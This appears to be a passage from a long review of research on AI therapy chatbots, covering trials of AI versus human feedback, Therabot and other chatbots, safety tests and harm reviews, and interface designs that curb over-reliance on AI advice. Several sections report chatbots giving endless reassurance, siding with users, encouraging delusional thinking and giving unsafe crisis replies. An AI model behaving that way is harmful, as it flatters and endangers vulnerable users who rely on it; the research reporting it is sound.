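| AI | AI | 44 | 22 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 35 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30 |
| Human | Human | 45 | 58 |
| No feedback, course only | – | 44 | – |
| Waiting list | – | 43 | – |

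Before anyone was assigned to a group, 349 applicants to the trial rated the treatment's credibility twice, once imagining feedback from a human and once from an AI. They found it more credible with a human (35.0 compared with 30.0), and 74% gave the human version the higher score. Of the eventual participants, 49% said they would prefer a human, 13% said an AI, and most of the rest had no preference.

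The main outcome was the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68 on which higher scores mean more anxiety. Participants began at about 40.

| Comparison after nine weeks | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback minus human feedback | 1.15 | −3.62 to 5.91 |
| Told AI minus told human | −0.73 | −5.52 to 4.06 |
| Any feedback minus no feedback | 0.96 | −4.69 to 6.60 |
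| Any treatment minus waiting list | −13.64 | −17.96 to −9.31 |

The course worked well, but neither the actual nor the stated source of the feedback made a measurable difference to its results or to the therapeutic alliance, which participants rated every week. Depression, general anxiety and unwanted effects of treatment also did not differ measurably between AI and human feedback.

### What the trial could have detected

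The lack of a measurable difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers wanted to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI feedback was not worse than human feedback by more than a set margin, here 3.32 points. The interval extends to 5.91 points, so the trial did not show this. It also did not show that AI feedback was worse.

The trial stopped at 263 of a planned 480 participants, and only about half of those who received feedback completed the final questionnaire. The confidence interval extends nearly 4.8 points on either side of the estimate, so the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority even if it had found no difference between the two kinds of feedback. With 480 participants and the same dropout rate, the interval would still have extended about 3.5 points each way, and a finding of no difference would have narrowly failed too.

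In a further analysis, Hlynsson and colleagues estimated a 79% probability that the true difference lies within the margin, a 17% probability that AI feedback is worse by more than the margin, and a 4% probability that it is better by more than the margin. Among people who completed the final questionnaire, human feedback led by 3.12 points. This estimate is less reliable because people who finish a course may differ from those who don't, but it is a reason not to treat AI and human feedback as equal yet.

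A more basic problem is that neither AI nor human feedback did better than the course alone. If the feedback had no effect, it didn't matter who wrote it, and even poor feedback might have matched good feedback. Only 20 of the 44 people without feedback completed the final questionnaire, so the study may have missed a benefit. Until a trial shows that the feedback helps, similar results from AI and human feedback are little evidence that AI can do a therapist's job.

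The test of belief was also weak because people who had been promised human feedback were not convinced they were getting it. They averaged 46.5 on the belief scale, slightly on the AI side of "no idea", compared with 26.5 for those told it was AI. Everyone knew that deception was possible, which may explain their doubt. Firmer beliefs might matter more. In an earlier trial cited by Hlynsson and colleagues, people with social anxiety who took the drug escitalopram but thought it was an active placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking.

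The researchers registered the trial only in April 2026, as recruitment was ending. They say they fixed the margin in advance, but registering the trial publicly before it began would have let others confirm this. Carlbring has also received fees from OpenAI, whose models the trial used.

The AI also had a narrow task. It commented once a week on exercises that people had designed, and it did not choose the treatment or hold a conversation. The researchers had screened participants for severe depression and suicide risk. In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), Carlbring says the trial has not shown that AI can replace psychologists.

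### A review that changed nothing

The psychologist who read the AI's drafts did not alter any of them, so participants received exactly what the model had written. This makes the trial more informative in one respect, because human editing cannot explain the results.

It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the drafts. They may all have been good, or the psychologist may have missed faults, as professionals often do when they check AI output. The psychologist may also have noticed weaknesses, such as the lack of challenge that clinicians criticised in Lamm and colleagues' experiment, but thought them too small to correct.

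A count of zero alterations can be used to estimate only how often this psychologist would object to a draft. If there had been 400 drafts, for example, we could be fairly confident that the psychologist would object to fewer than 1% of similar ones. The share with faults could be much higher. To estimate that share, researchers would have to ask other clinicians to assess the drafts independently, or plant known errors and count how many the psychologist caught.

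The result also doesn't show that review is unnecessary. Review may mainly serve to catch rare dangerous messages, and 88 people over nine weeks are too few to show how often those occur. Even in this screened group, 11 participants reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire about negative effects. A service that dropped review because it had never changed anything would be relying on the AI to handle such cases without having tested whether it could.

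Carlbring hopes that a psychologist who only has to approve drafts could help more patients. That depends on the psychologist reading a draft much faster than they could write one, but reading faster makes them less likely to notice problems.

### Trust, ratings, choices and outcomes

Someone can distrust AI therapy, rate an AI's reply above a therapist's, still choose the therapist, and improve about as much with either. These results are compatible because each depends on something different. Stated trust reflects what people think of AI in general, often before they have tried it for therapy. Ratings depend mostly on the words of the reply and less on whether it is labeled as AI or human. Choices also depend on things beyond the words, such as whether people expect to be judged or want a person's attention.

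In Stockholm, taking the course lowered anxiety by nearly 14 points compared with waiting, but adding feedback made no detectable difference. The exercises probably produced most of the improvement. If so, the source of the feedback could have had little effect. The source could matter more in a therapy that relies more on the relationship with the therapist.

High ratings do not guarantee that people feel helped by the same words in the same way. In Shi and Fang's experiments, the AI's lead over human strangers depended largely on whether people had wanted an AI. Praise does not guarantee recovery either. According to Stockholm University, some participants who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well and that their therapist had chosen the right profession. On average, though, AI feedback led to no better results than human feedback or the course alone.

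People rate AI text higher when they think a human wrote it, so a clinic might be tempted to hide its use of AI. Ruben and colleagues consider disclosure an ethical obligation even though it may lower ratings. The Stockholm trial found no sign that telling people about the AI made treatment less effective, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss or a moderate gain.

Expectations still affect who gets treated. The Stockholm recruitment material mentioned AI, so people strongly opposed to it may never have applied, and the trial cannot show how well the treatment would have worked for them. If they turn down AI-supported treatment in ordinary care, they cannot benefit from it. Some might change their minds after trying it, as many participants did after five minutes in Shi and Fang's experiments. Those participants became more willing to talk to an AI, but there was no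 evidence that it had improved their health.

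## Whether high ratings go with good and safe treatment

A reply can please its reader and still be poor treatment, because some treatments involve doing things people would rather avoid. In CBT for anxiety, therapists challenge catastrophic predictions and use exposure, in which people face what they fear, safely and in a planned way, until they fear and avoid it less (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*).

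Sometimes a therapist has to withhold reassurance. Suppose someone who is terrified of illness asks whether a headache could be a brain tumour. A chatbot kindly explains that this is very unlikely, which is true, and most raters would probably approve. But the person feels calmer for only an hour and then asks again. Each answer makes the next question more likely, because the person never learns to tolerate the doubt. A CBT therapist would at some point stop answering and help the person learn to tolerate it. A chatbot can answer the same question twenty times a day, and each reply would look good if rated on its own.

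Ratings may even reward the wrong behaviour, since people tend to prefer and trust a chatbot that takes their side. But a chatbot could be less accommodating. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), the psychiatrist Michael Heinz imagines one that accompanies patients on the exposure exercises they now do alone between sessions. That could help people who would otherwise skip them. It could also teach patients that they are safe only with the phone in their hand, so they would eventually have to practise without it. Nobody could tell from the messages which of these effects the chatbot had had.

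### The Therabot trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the first published randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The trial tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College had trained on expert-curated therapy dialogues. The 210 participants were American adults with symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder (persistent, hard-to-control worry), or at high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems.

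The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to get access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. They used it for an average of about six hours.

*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's independent review of the trial, gives the results for each condition. In the table, the depression figures are the differences between the two groups' average improvements on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The other figures are standardised mean differences with 95% confidence intervals.

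| Therabot's advantage over the waiting list | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, in points | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Anxiety | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Concerns about weight | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

These differences are sizeable, but much smaller than the improvements reported in the news. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51%, anxiety by 31% and concerns about body image and weight by 19%. Those percentages describe only the Therabot users. Over eight weeks, their depression scores fell by 7.93 points, while the scores of people on the waiting list, who had no access to Therabot, fell by 4.22, more than half as much. If both groups started at about the same level, the waiting list improved by roughly 27%, which leaves about 24 percentage points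 attributable to Therabot.

Participants rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot at 3.59 on average, which Heinz and colleagues describe as comparable to outpatient psychotherapy. This is better evidence than strangers' ratings of a single reply, because the participants had used Therabot for weeks. But the outpatient figures come from other studies of different people. A client may also rate agreement on treatment goals highly because the chatbot accepted every goal they proposed.

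Staff read all of Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and contacted participants 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in total, so staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. But if each correction involved a different person, about one participant in eight received a reply that staff felt they had to correct.

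The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human monitoring. It cannot show what would have happened to those 13 participants without a correction, or whether staff would have learned of the 15 safety concerns in time without this monitoring.

### Why a waiting list cannot show equality with therapists

In the Dartmouth release, the trial's senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, calls the results comparable to those of people with access to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". Michigan Public's *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) reports that suitably trained bots can deliver therapy "with as much efficacy as — or more than — human clinicians".

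The trial did not compare Therabot with human clinicians, so that comparison depends on other studies. Suppose that patients in a trial of human therapy also improved by 8 points, but those on its waiting list improved by only 1. The therapy would have added 7 points, nearly twice as much as Therabot's 3.7. If those on the waiting list had improved by 6, the therapy would have added only 2. Either the therapist or the chatbot can therefore add more than the other even when their patients improve by similar amounts.

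Comparing Therabot with a waiting list also makes it hard to tell what helped. Therabot users received daily prompts, knew that staff were following their progress and probably expected to get better. People on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing yet, and some may have put off seeking other help. Both groups rated their own symptoms, so hope and disappointment could have affected their answers.

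The comparison is still useful because many people have no therapist. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For someone facing a long wait, whether Therabot is better than waiting may matter more than whether it matches a therapist. But that person could also use a self-help book or an online course, and the trial does not show whether Therabot is better than those. Heinz and colleagues call for trials that compare Therabot with an active control and with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

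### A therapy app against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports a small trial testing whether a purpose-built therapy chatbot works better than an ordinary one. The app, ChatMind, offered solution-focused therapy, a brief approach in which clients set a goal and look for small steps towards it. Over three weeks, 44 people were assigned to have nine sessions with ChatMind, 60 to talk to ChatGPT nine times about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only to fill in questionnaires.

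On the depression questionnaire used in the Therabot trial, the ChatMind group improved by 2.67 points more than the group without a chatbot, and the ChatGPT group by 2.47 points more. Both differences were statistically significant, although the ChatGPT comparison was exploratory. Neither reached 3.3 points, which Kuta gives as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit for anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

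ChatMind's lead over ChatGPT was a negligible 0.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. A difference at either end would be nearly as large as the chatbots' whole estimated benefit. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the therapy design helped, but it was too small to rule out that the design accounted for most of the benefit.

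Many participants also lost interest, although they began with favourable attitudes to AI therapy. Only 39% of the ChatMind group and 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all their sessions. Kuta's text implies that 92 of the 147 participants returned for the final questionnaire, but the table of participants lists only 71 who did not drop out. People with more positive views of AI were more likely to return, so the results may over-represent those who already liked the idea of AI therapy.

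The participants were not in psychiatric treatment, and the researchers recruited some of them through another app from ChatMind's parent company. The trial is a reasonable test of whether such a study is feasible, but it is weak evidence about seriously ill people.

### Feedback that kept people taking part

*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, by Sekizawa and colleagues, reports a much larger trial that distinguishes keeping people engaged from making them better. The researchers randomly assigned 1,187 adults in Japan to a six-session online CBT course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. In the AI version, an animated character responded to people's written exercises with empathetic messages and advice. In the other version, the character gave neutral replies such as "Uh-huh". The researchers told both course groups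 only that the course used "the latest technology", so differing expectations are unlikely to explain the results.

| Average depression score, from 0 to 27 | AI feedback | No AI feedback | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8.79 | 8.73 | 8.81 |
| After seven weeks | 7.90 | 7.75 | 8.28 |
| Three months later | 7.37 | 7.17 | 7.86 |

The AI feedback helped people continue. About half of each group did an exercise in the first week. By the sixth, participation had fallen to about 30% without the feedback but stayed just above 40% with it. Yet people who got feedback were no less depressed than those who didn't, and neither group did significantly better than the waiting list. Satisfaction with the course was also about the same in both groups. A company that looked only at participation would have judged the feedback a success despite the lack of improvement in symptoms.

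People who received an empathetic message in the first week had about ten times the odds of continuing. This is weak evidence that empathy kept people going, because they had to do an exercise to receive such a message. Some of the difference may be due to how keen they already were.

So and colleagues did find one possible benefit among people with at least mild symptoms who attended half or more of the sessions. Three months after the course, the share scoring 10 or more, a common threshold for probable depression, was 15 percentage points lower with AI feedback than on the waiting list. The researchers suggest that empathy may work slowly but have a longer-lasting effect. However, the people given AI feedback had been selected for persisting with the course, while those on the waiting list could not be selected this way. The researchers also ran many tests without adjusting for the number.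 In the same analysis, the course without AI feedback also showed an advantage at seven weeks, but it later disappeared.

The trial is also older than its publication date suggests. Its ethics approval number, 20150807, points to 2015, and its software matched people's writing against past responses instead of using a modern language model. A current chatbot could give far better feedback. Most participants also had only mild symptoms, which left little room for improvement. But taking part is different from getting better, whatever the technology, and written feedback made no measurable difference to anxiety in the Stockholm trial either.

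### A chatbot against student counsellors

Huang and colleagues came closer to testing a chatbot against people. They assigned 90 young adults with anxiety to eight hours of text-based CBT with either a chatbot or a trained student counsellor, or to no treatment. The students pretended to be an AI, and everyone in treatment believed they were talking to one. This removes the label effect, so differences between the two treatment groups should come from the help itself.

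Average anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, fell by 1.94 points with the chatbot and 3.57 with the student counsellors. In the main analysis, neither group ended up significantly less anxious than the untreated group. When the researchers left out the three people who had dropped out, the student-counsellor group did significantly better than the untreated group. That result is fragile because it depends on how the analysis handles three people, and the trial did not establish that the students reduced anxiety more than the chatbot did.

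The two groups differed more clearly in how much participants felt they had benefited than in their anxiety scores. On a benefit questionnaire scored from 15 to 75, those with student counsellors averaged 63.7 and those with the chatbot 54.0. In interviews, people described the chatbot as formulaic and some of its suggestions as impractical, while the students prompted deeper reflection. The students were rated higher even though the participants they counselled thought they were talking to a machine. Those participants also found the students somewhat mechanical, perhaps because the students were imitating an AI.

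The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the trial took place in 2024, and a current model might do much better. Qualified therapists might also do better than the student counsellors, who had three months of training and an experienced supervisor. The trial therefore cannot show how today's chatbots compare with professional therapists. The researchers also selected the participants as a subgroup of a larger project, and the paper's dates conflict. They report that they settled the selection criteria in April 2024, after the initial data collection, but also that the trial ran from August to October that year.

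### What the pooled trials show

Combining trials makes the average effect more precise, but it does not correct for weak comparisons in those trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. Two other reviews cover overlapping kinds of chatbot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools studies of chatbots that deliver CBT, and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* pools studies of university students. The table gives their standardised mean differences, where a negative number means fewer symptoms with the chatbot.

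| Trials pooled | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| CBT chatbots | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| Students, compared with little or no treatment | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |

With a difference of 0.21, a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less depressed than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 56% of the time, rising to about 61% with a difference of 0.40. Chatbots seem to reduce depression a little in the short term, but the reviews disagree about anxiety.

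Even the small effect of generative AI on depression is uncertain. A stricter way of calculating its interval gives −0.46 to 0.04, which includes zero. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk, and few trials followed people for more than three months. Yesil's headline that AI "fails to prove" its value is fair if readers don't take it as proof that AI has no value.

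The student review also includes two studies that compared a chatbot with another conversational program. They found no reliable advantage for either program on depression, with an estimate of 0.17 in favour of the other program and an interval from −0.58 to 0.91. Two studies are too few to settle the matter, but this kind of comparison is needed to separate the effect of a particular chatbot from the effect of having something to talk to.

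In Yesil's account of the generative AI trials, too, higher ratings did not clearly go with greater benefit. The generative chatbots seemed more empathetic than older rule-based programs and held users' attention better. But they did not produce a stronger therapeutic alliance than other active conversational programs, and the trials could not show that the reduction in symptoms came from the generative part.

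### Tests of dangerous replies

A treatment that helps on average can still harm some people, and trials of a few hundred volunteers will miss rare harms. So researchers also send chatbots messages written as if by people in danger and ask clinicians to judge the replies. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested whether language models showed stigma towards people with mental illness and how they replied to delusions and hints of suicide. The models, including larger and newer ones, showed stigma, and some of their replies encouraged delusional thinking.

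Such tests are hard because a safe reply may depend on recognizing the risk behind a question that looks purely factual. Raters normally reward replies that help with exactly what the user asks, but in these cases such replies can be unsafe. A kind, validating reply can also be dangerous when the user has delusions.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 18 studies that tested chatbots with invented messages or standard sets of questions. Chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when someone asked directly about suicide. But they sometimes rated severe cases as either more or less serious than professionals did, gave inconsistent or incomplete advice, or showed less empathy towards some groups of people. Reply quality also varied widely across 14 popular chatbots, so a safe reply from one is little reason to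 trust another.

Companies have changed their models since many of these tests. Diel and colleagues report that OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025 with protections meant to stop harmful conversations from escalating, and that early independent analyses still found risks. Even that update is now old, so the earlier failure rates should not be applied to the chatbots of late 2026. However, greater ability does not prove that the failures have gone. A new model can answer far more questions about psychosis correctly than its predecessor and still agree too readily with a deluded user. To find out, researchers need to repeat the same tests on each new model, preferably with long conversations as well as single messages.

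### What the harms review can and cannot count

In a review published in August 2026, Diel and colleagues examined 119 papers on how chatbots might damage mental health. They list 22 kinds of risk and harm, including suicide, psychosis, emotional dependence, false information and the sudden loss of a chatbot that someone relies on.

The list of 22 comes from only 32 of the papers, all of them conceptual work such as editorials and theoretical articles. Data security, the most frequent concern, appears in 13 papers, and false information and bias appear in 12 each. These numbers show only how many papers raised a concern, and Diel and colleagues say it remains unclear how often the harms occur and how much they affect users.

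The more direct studies also have gaps. Of the 29 studies on using chatbots for mental health support, only two examined conversations with actual patients. One survey suggested that harmful content seldom affected regular users' mental health, but nobody had established whether inappropriate replies make users' mental health worse.

Across 36 papers, people who depended emotionally on chatbots tended to be lonelier, more anxious or more depressed, but this may be because troubled people turn to chatbots more. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, while dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In the 28-day study with OpenAI, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so it is unclear whether heavier use caused those outcomes.

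Small tests also cannot show that a harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one in 1,000 people in serious distress. A test with 100 invented messages would find no dangerous reply about 90% of the time. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users, about 0.15% of the total, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. At a rate of one in 1,000, more than 1,000 of them would receive a dangerous reply. OpenAI made this estimate with its own software, without independent checks, and the estimate does not mean that ChatGPT caused the distress.

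### Lawsuits and reported deaths

Families have accused chatbot companies of contributing to suicides. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the family of a teenager who reportedly died by suicide after forming an emotional relationship with one of its chatbots. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and a death after heavy chatbot use does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it. Diel and colleagues likewise treat the suits in their review as allegations on which no court had ruled.

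News reports have the same limit. ICT&Health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles about 36 cases of mental health crises allegedly linked to chatbots. Such cases can show how a conversation might go wrong, and one well-documented case may justify changing a product. They cannot show how often this happens, because journalists report tragedies and not the many conversations that end harmlessly. Cases that nobody connects with a chatbot also go unreported, so the true number could be higher or lower than the reports suggest.

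The trials and the reported harms also mostly involve different kinds of chatbot use. In the trials, researchers usually screen volunteers, give them a particular program for a few weeks and watch for problems. Diel and colleagues point out that the severe harms have mostly involved general-purpose chatbots that people used on their own. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, 22% of American adults and 13% of those under 18 have asked chatbots for mental health advice. We can't infer much about the safety of those conversations from a good result for Therabot, or about Therabot from a death linked to a companion chatbot.

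### Where trust fits the evidence

People who expect a kind, clear reply from a chatbot will usually get one. People with mild or moderate depression also have some reason to expect a chatbot to help a little over a few weeks, compared with doing nothing. Trust on both points is fairly well calibrated, as long as people don't judge how much a chatbot helps by how kind its replies are.

The evidence does not show that chatbots are as good as therapists, and it does not support relying on a chatbot alone in a crisis. When the Therabot results came out, Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, given the range of dangerous situations it might encounter. Models have improved greatly since then, but the newer ones still need their own safety tests.

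Nobody yet knows how often ordinary chatbots harm vulnerable users, whether the benefits last, or how a current model would compare with qualified therapists over a full course of treatment. The evidence is too limited to be sure either that chatbots are dangerous for most users or that they are safe.

Users cannot easily tell from their own experience whether a chatbot is helping them. People often look for help when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever they do. In the Therabot trial, depression scores among people on the waiting list fell by more than four points in eight weeks. If they had spent those weeks talking to a pleasant but useless chatbot, many would probably have credited it with their improvement.

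## Interface measures that make users check and decide

Users have meaningful control over AI advice when they can form their own view before seeing it, see reasons to doubt it, change or reject it, and leave the conversation. For example, a tenant who asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit has control if they can read the lease and form an opinion first, find out which clause and law the answer relies on, correct a wrong date and get a new answer, and stop at any point to ask a housing adviser. A "reject" button provides only part of this control, because a tenant who sees no reason to doubt the answer is unlikely to press it.

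Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) set a similar standard in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*. They argue that users need to know what evidence supports a claim and how strongly, and need to be able to question, revise or override the output. A citation alone is not enough, because users must also be able to tell whether the source supports the specific claim. They also want a system to tell users what to do about its limitations, and to keep doing so when users press for a firmer answer. Their framework is philosophical and they report no experiment, so it cannot show which designs give users this control.

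The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override the output. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, doubt that this is enough, because overseers can adopt the AI's errors and repeat them.

Any measure that makes people reject more advice of every kind will lower over-reliance and raise under-reliance. A good test therefore counts both errors.

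### Explanations

Showing users an AI's reasons is meant to help them spot bad advice, but when the AI is more accurate than they are, it can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to accept more of the advice. This could explain why, in early studies, people who saw an AI's reasons did better than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in those studies the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%.

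Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations do more than persuade, using questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and written reasons for the logic questions.

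People with the AI's help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in every condition, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance beyond showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Highlighting the evidence for an AI's answer could mislead users when that answer is wrong. For example, if a beer review opens with praise but ends by condemning the beer, an AI might wrongly call it positive and highlight the praise, and a reader may stop there. In a pilot study with 50 beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both answers in different colours reduced this problem, but people did better overall with highlights for one answer. In a later test, users saw arguments for both answers only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly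 improve accuracy over other explanations.

Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI perform together. That average can hide a difference between explanations that argue for an answer and explanations that help someone check it. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted route that ran through a wall reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes because it made the answer easy to check. The law school questions had no similarly easy way to check an answer.

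### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes users think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely judge each AI explanation on its merits and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is.

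Their 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had few carbohydrates and a similar flavour. One group worked alone. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with an explanation, and one of these also saw its confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three groups each had a forcing function:

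- people had to click a button to see the suggestion
- people had to decide first, and could then change their answer after seeing the suggestion
- people had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear

The forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the two ordinary designs, but people still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. They found these designs harder to use, and liked and trusted them less.

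Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average than people who avoid it, so forcing functions could widen the gap between careful and careless users. Deciding before seeing the advice may also make people stick with a wrong answer when the advice is good.

Forcing functions are harder to design for long documents than for single suggestions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the corresponding drafts contained the same errors.

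One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the output. A response counted as over-reliance if it accepted output that contained an error.

People who answered the question about assumptions over-relied least, and people who answered the what-if question over-relied most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not establish that either question is better than none. The control group may also have checked more carefully than ordinary users would, because everyone had to rate twice how ready the output was for use and knew that good feedback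 could earn a bonus.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite. People who answered the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of writing accurate feedback. The analysis also found that people did better on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw figures show they did worse. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had actually predicted inaccurate feedback, but Ghosh and colleagues do not explain them, so the benefit of the assumptions question remains uncertain.

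As in Buçinca's experiment, the measure that people rated highest was not the one with the least over-reliance. People who answered both questions found them more helpful than people who answered only one did. But people disliked the questions less than in that experiment, and none of the questions significantly increased overall reported mental effort. In separate interviews with 12 people, half preferred the assumptions question overall, and one said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

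### Warnings

A warning is easy to add to an interface and takes a few seconds to read. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments where people acted as doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. An AI gave a recommendation on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60-to-40 split between the colours. People then classified another 25 samples without the AI, which tested whether they had learned to repeat its mistake.

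In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general message that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third added a group that read the message but worked without the AI's help.

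| Errors on the kind of sample the AI got wrong | While the AI was on | Afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
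| Experiment 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but their first experiment only weakly supports this. Students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those told nothing, though only in the second half of the relevant samples. The number of errors did not differ significantly between students given the error rate and those given the accuracy.

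The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, a repeat of the second, the warned group made almost as many errors as the unwarned group while the AI was on. After it was turned off, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the direct comparison does not show that the warning had an effect. The researchers still conclude that it protected people from adopting the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI.

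Over the first 60 samples, people with the AI made about four errors on average, whether or not they had read the warning, while people working alone made about two. However, the task was so easy that nobody needed help. An AI that was right five times out of six could have helped far more on a harder task.

People could tell that the AI made mistakes without being warned. In the third experiment, both groups that used it estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%, but still accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations. Users can know how often an AI errs without knowing which answers to reject. Warnings on individual answers can help them identify those answers, which may be why trained physicians did better when they saw traffic-light ratings of each recommendation.

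Warnings can also cause under-reliance. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. Their own warnings did not lead people to reject correct answers, but those answers were easy to recognize as correct.

### An extra click before AI help

Another approach makes the advice slightly harder to get without changing it. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, asked 100 people multiple-choice questions about American foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. They first used a short quiz to estimate how much each person knew about each subject. In the main part, everyone could click a button to see the AI's answer.

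People in the friction group saw a second button in any subject where they had outscored the AI. A message beside it showed both scores and asked whether they really wanted to see the AI's answer. Of the 53 people in this group, 49 saw the button in mathematics, 42 in foreign policy, 12 in computer science and none in biology.

The friction group looked at the AI's answers significantly less often in every subject, and their accuracy hardly changed:

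| Subject | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy without the second button | People's accuracy in the friction group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | about 30% | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | about 90% | 67% | 67% |

The biology result is surprising because the second button never appeared there. The measure against over-reliance also affected the subject in which the AI could help most, and where people therefore had good reason to ask for advice. Their accuracy in biology did not suffer, but people with unrestricted access had not gained much from the AI there either.

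Collins and colleagues suggest that people who read about the AI's poor scores in other subjects assumed it was weak in biology too, or became more confident in themselves. The friction group gave lower estimates of the AI's ability and higher estimates of their own in all four subjects, but the differences were small compared with their margins of error.

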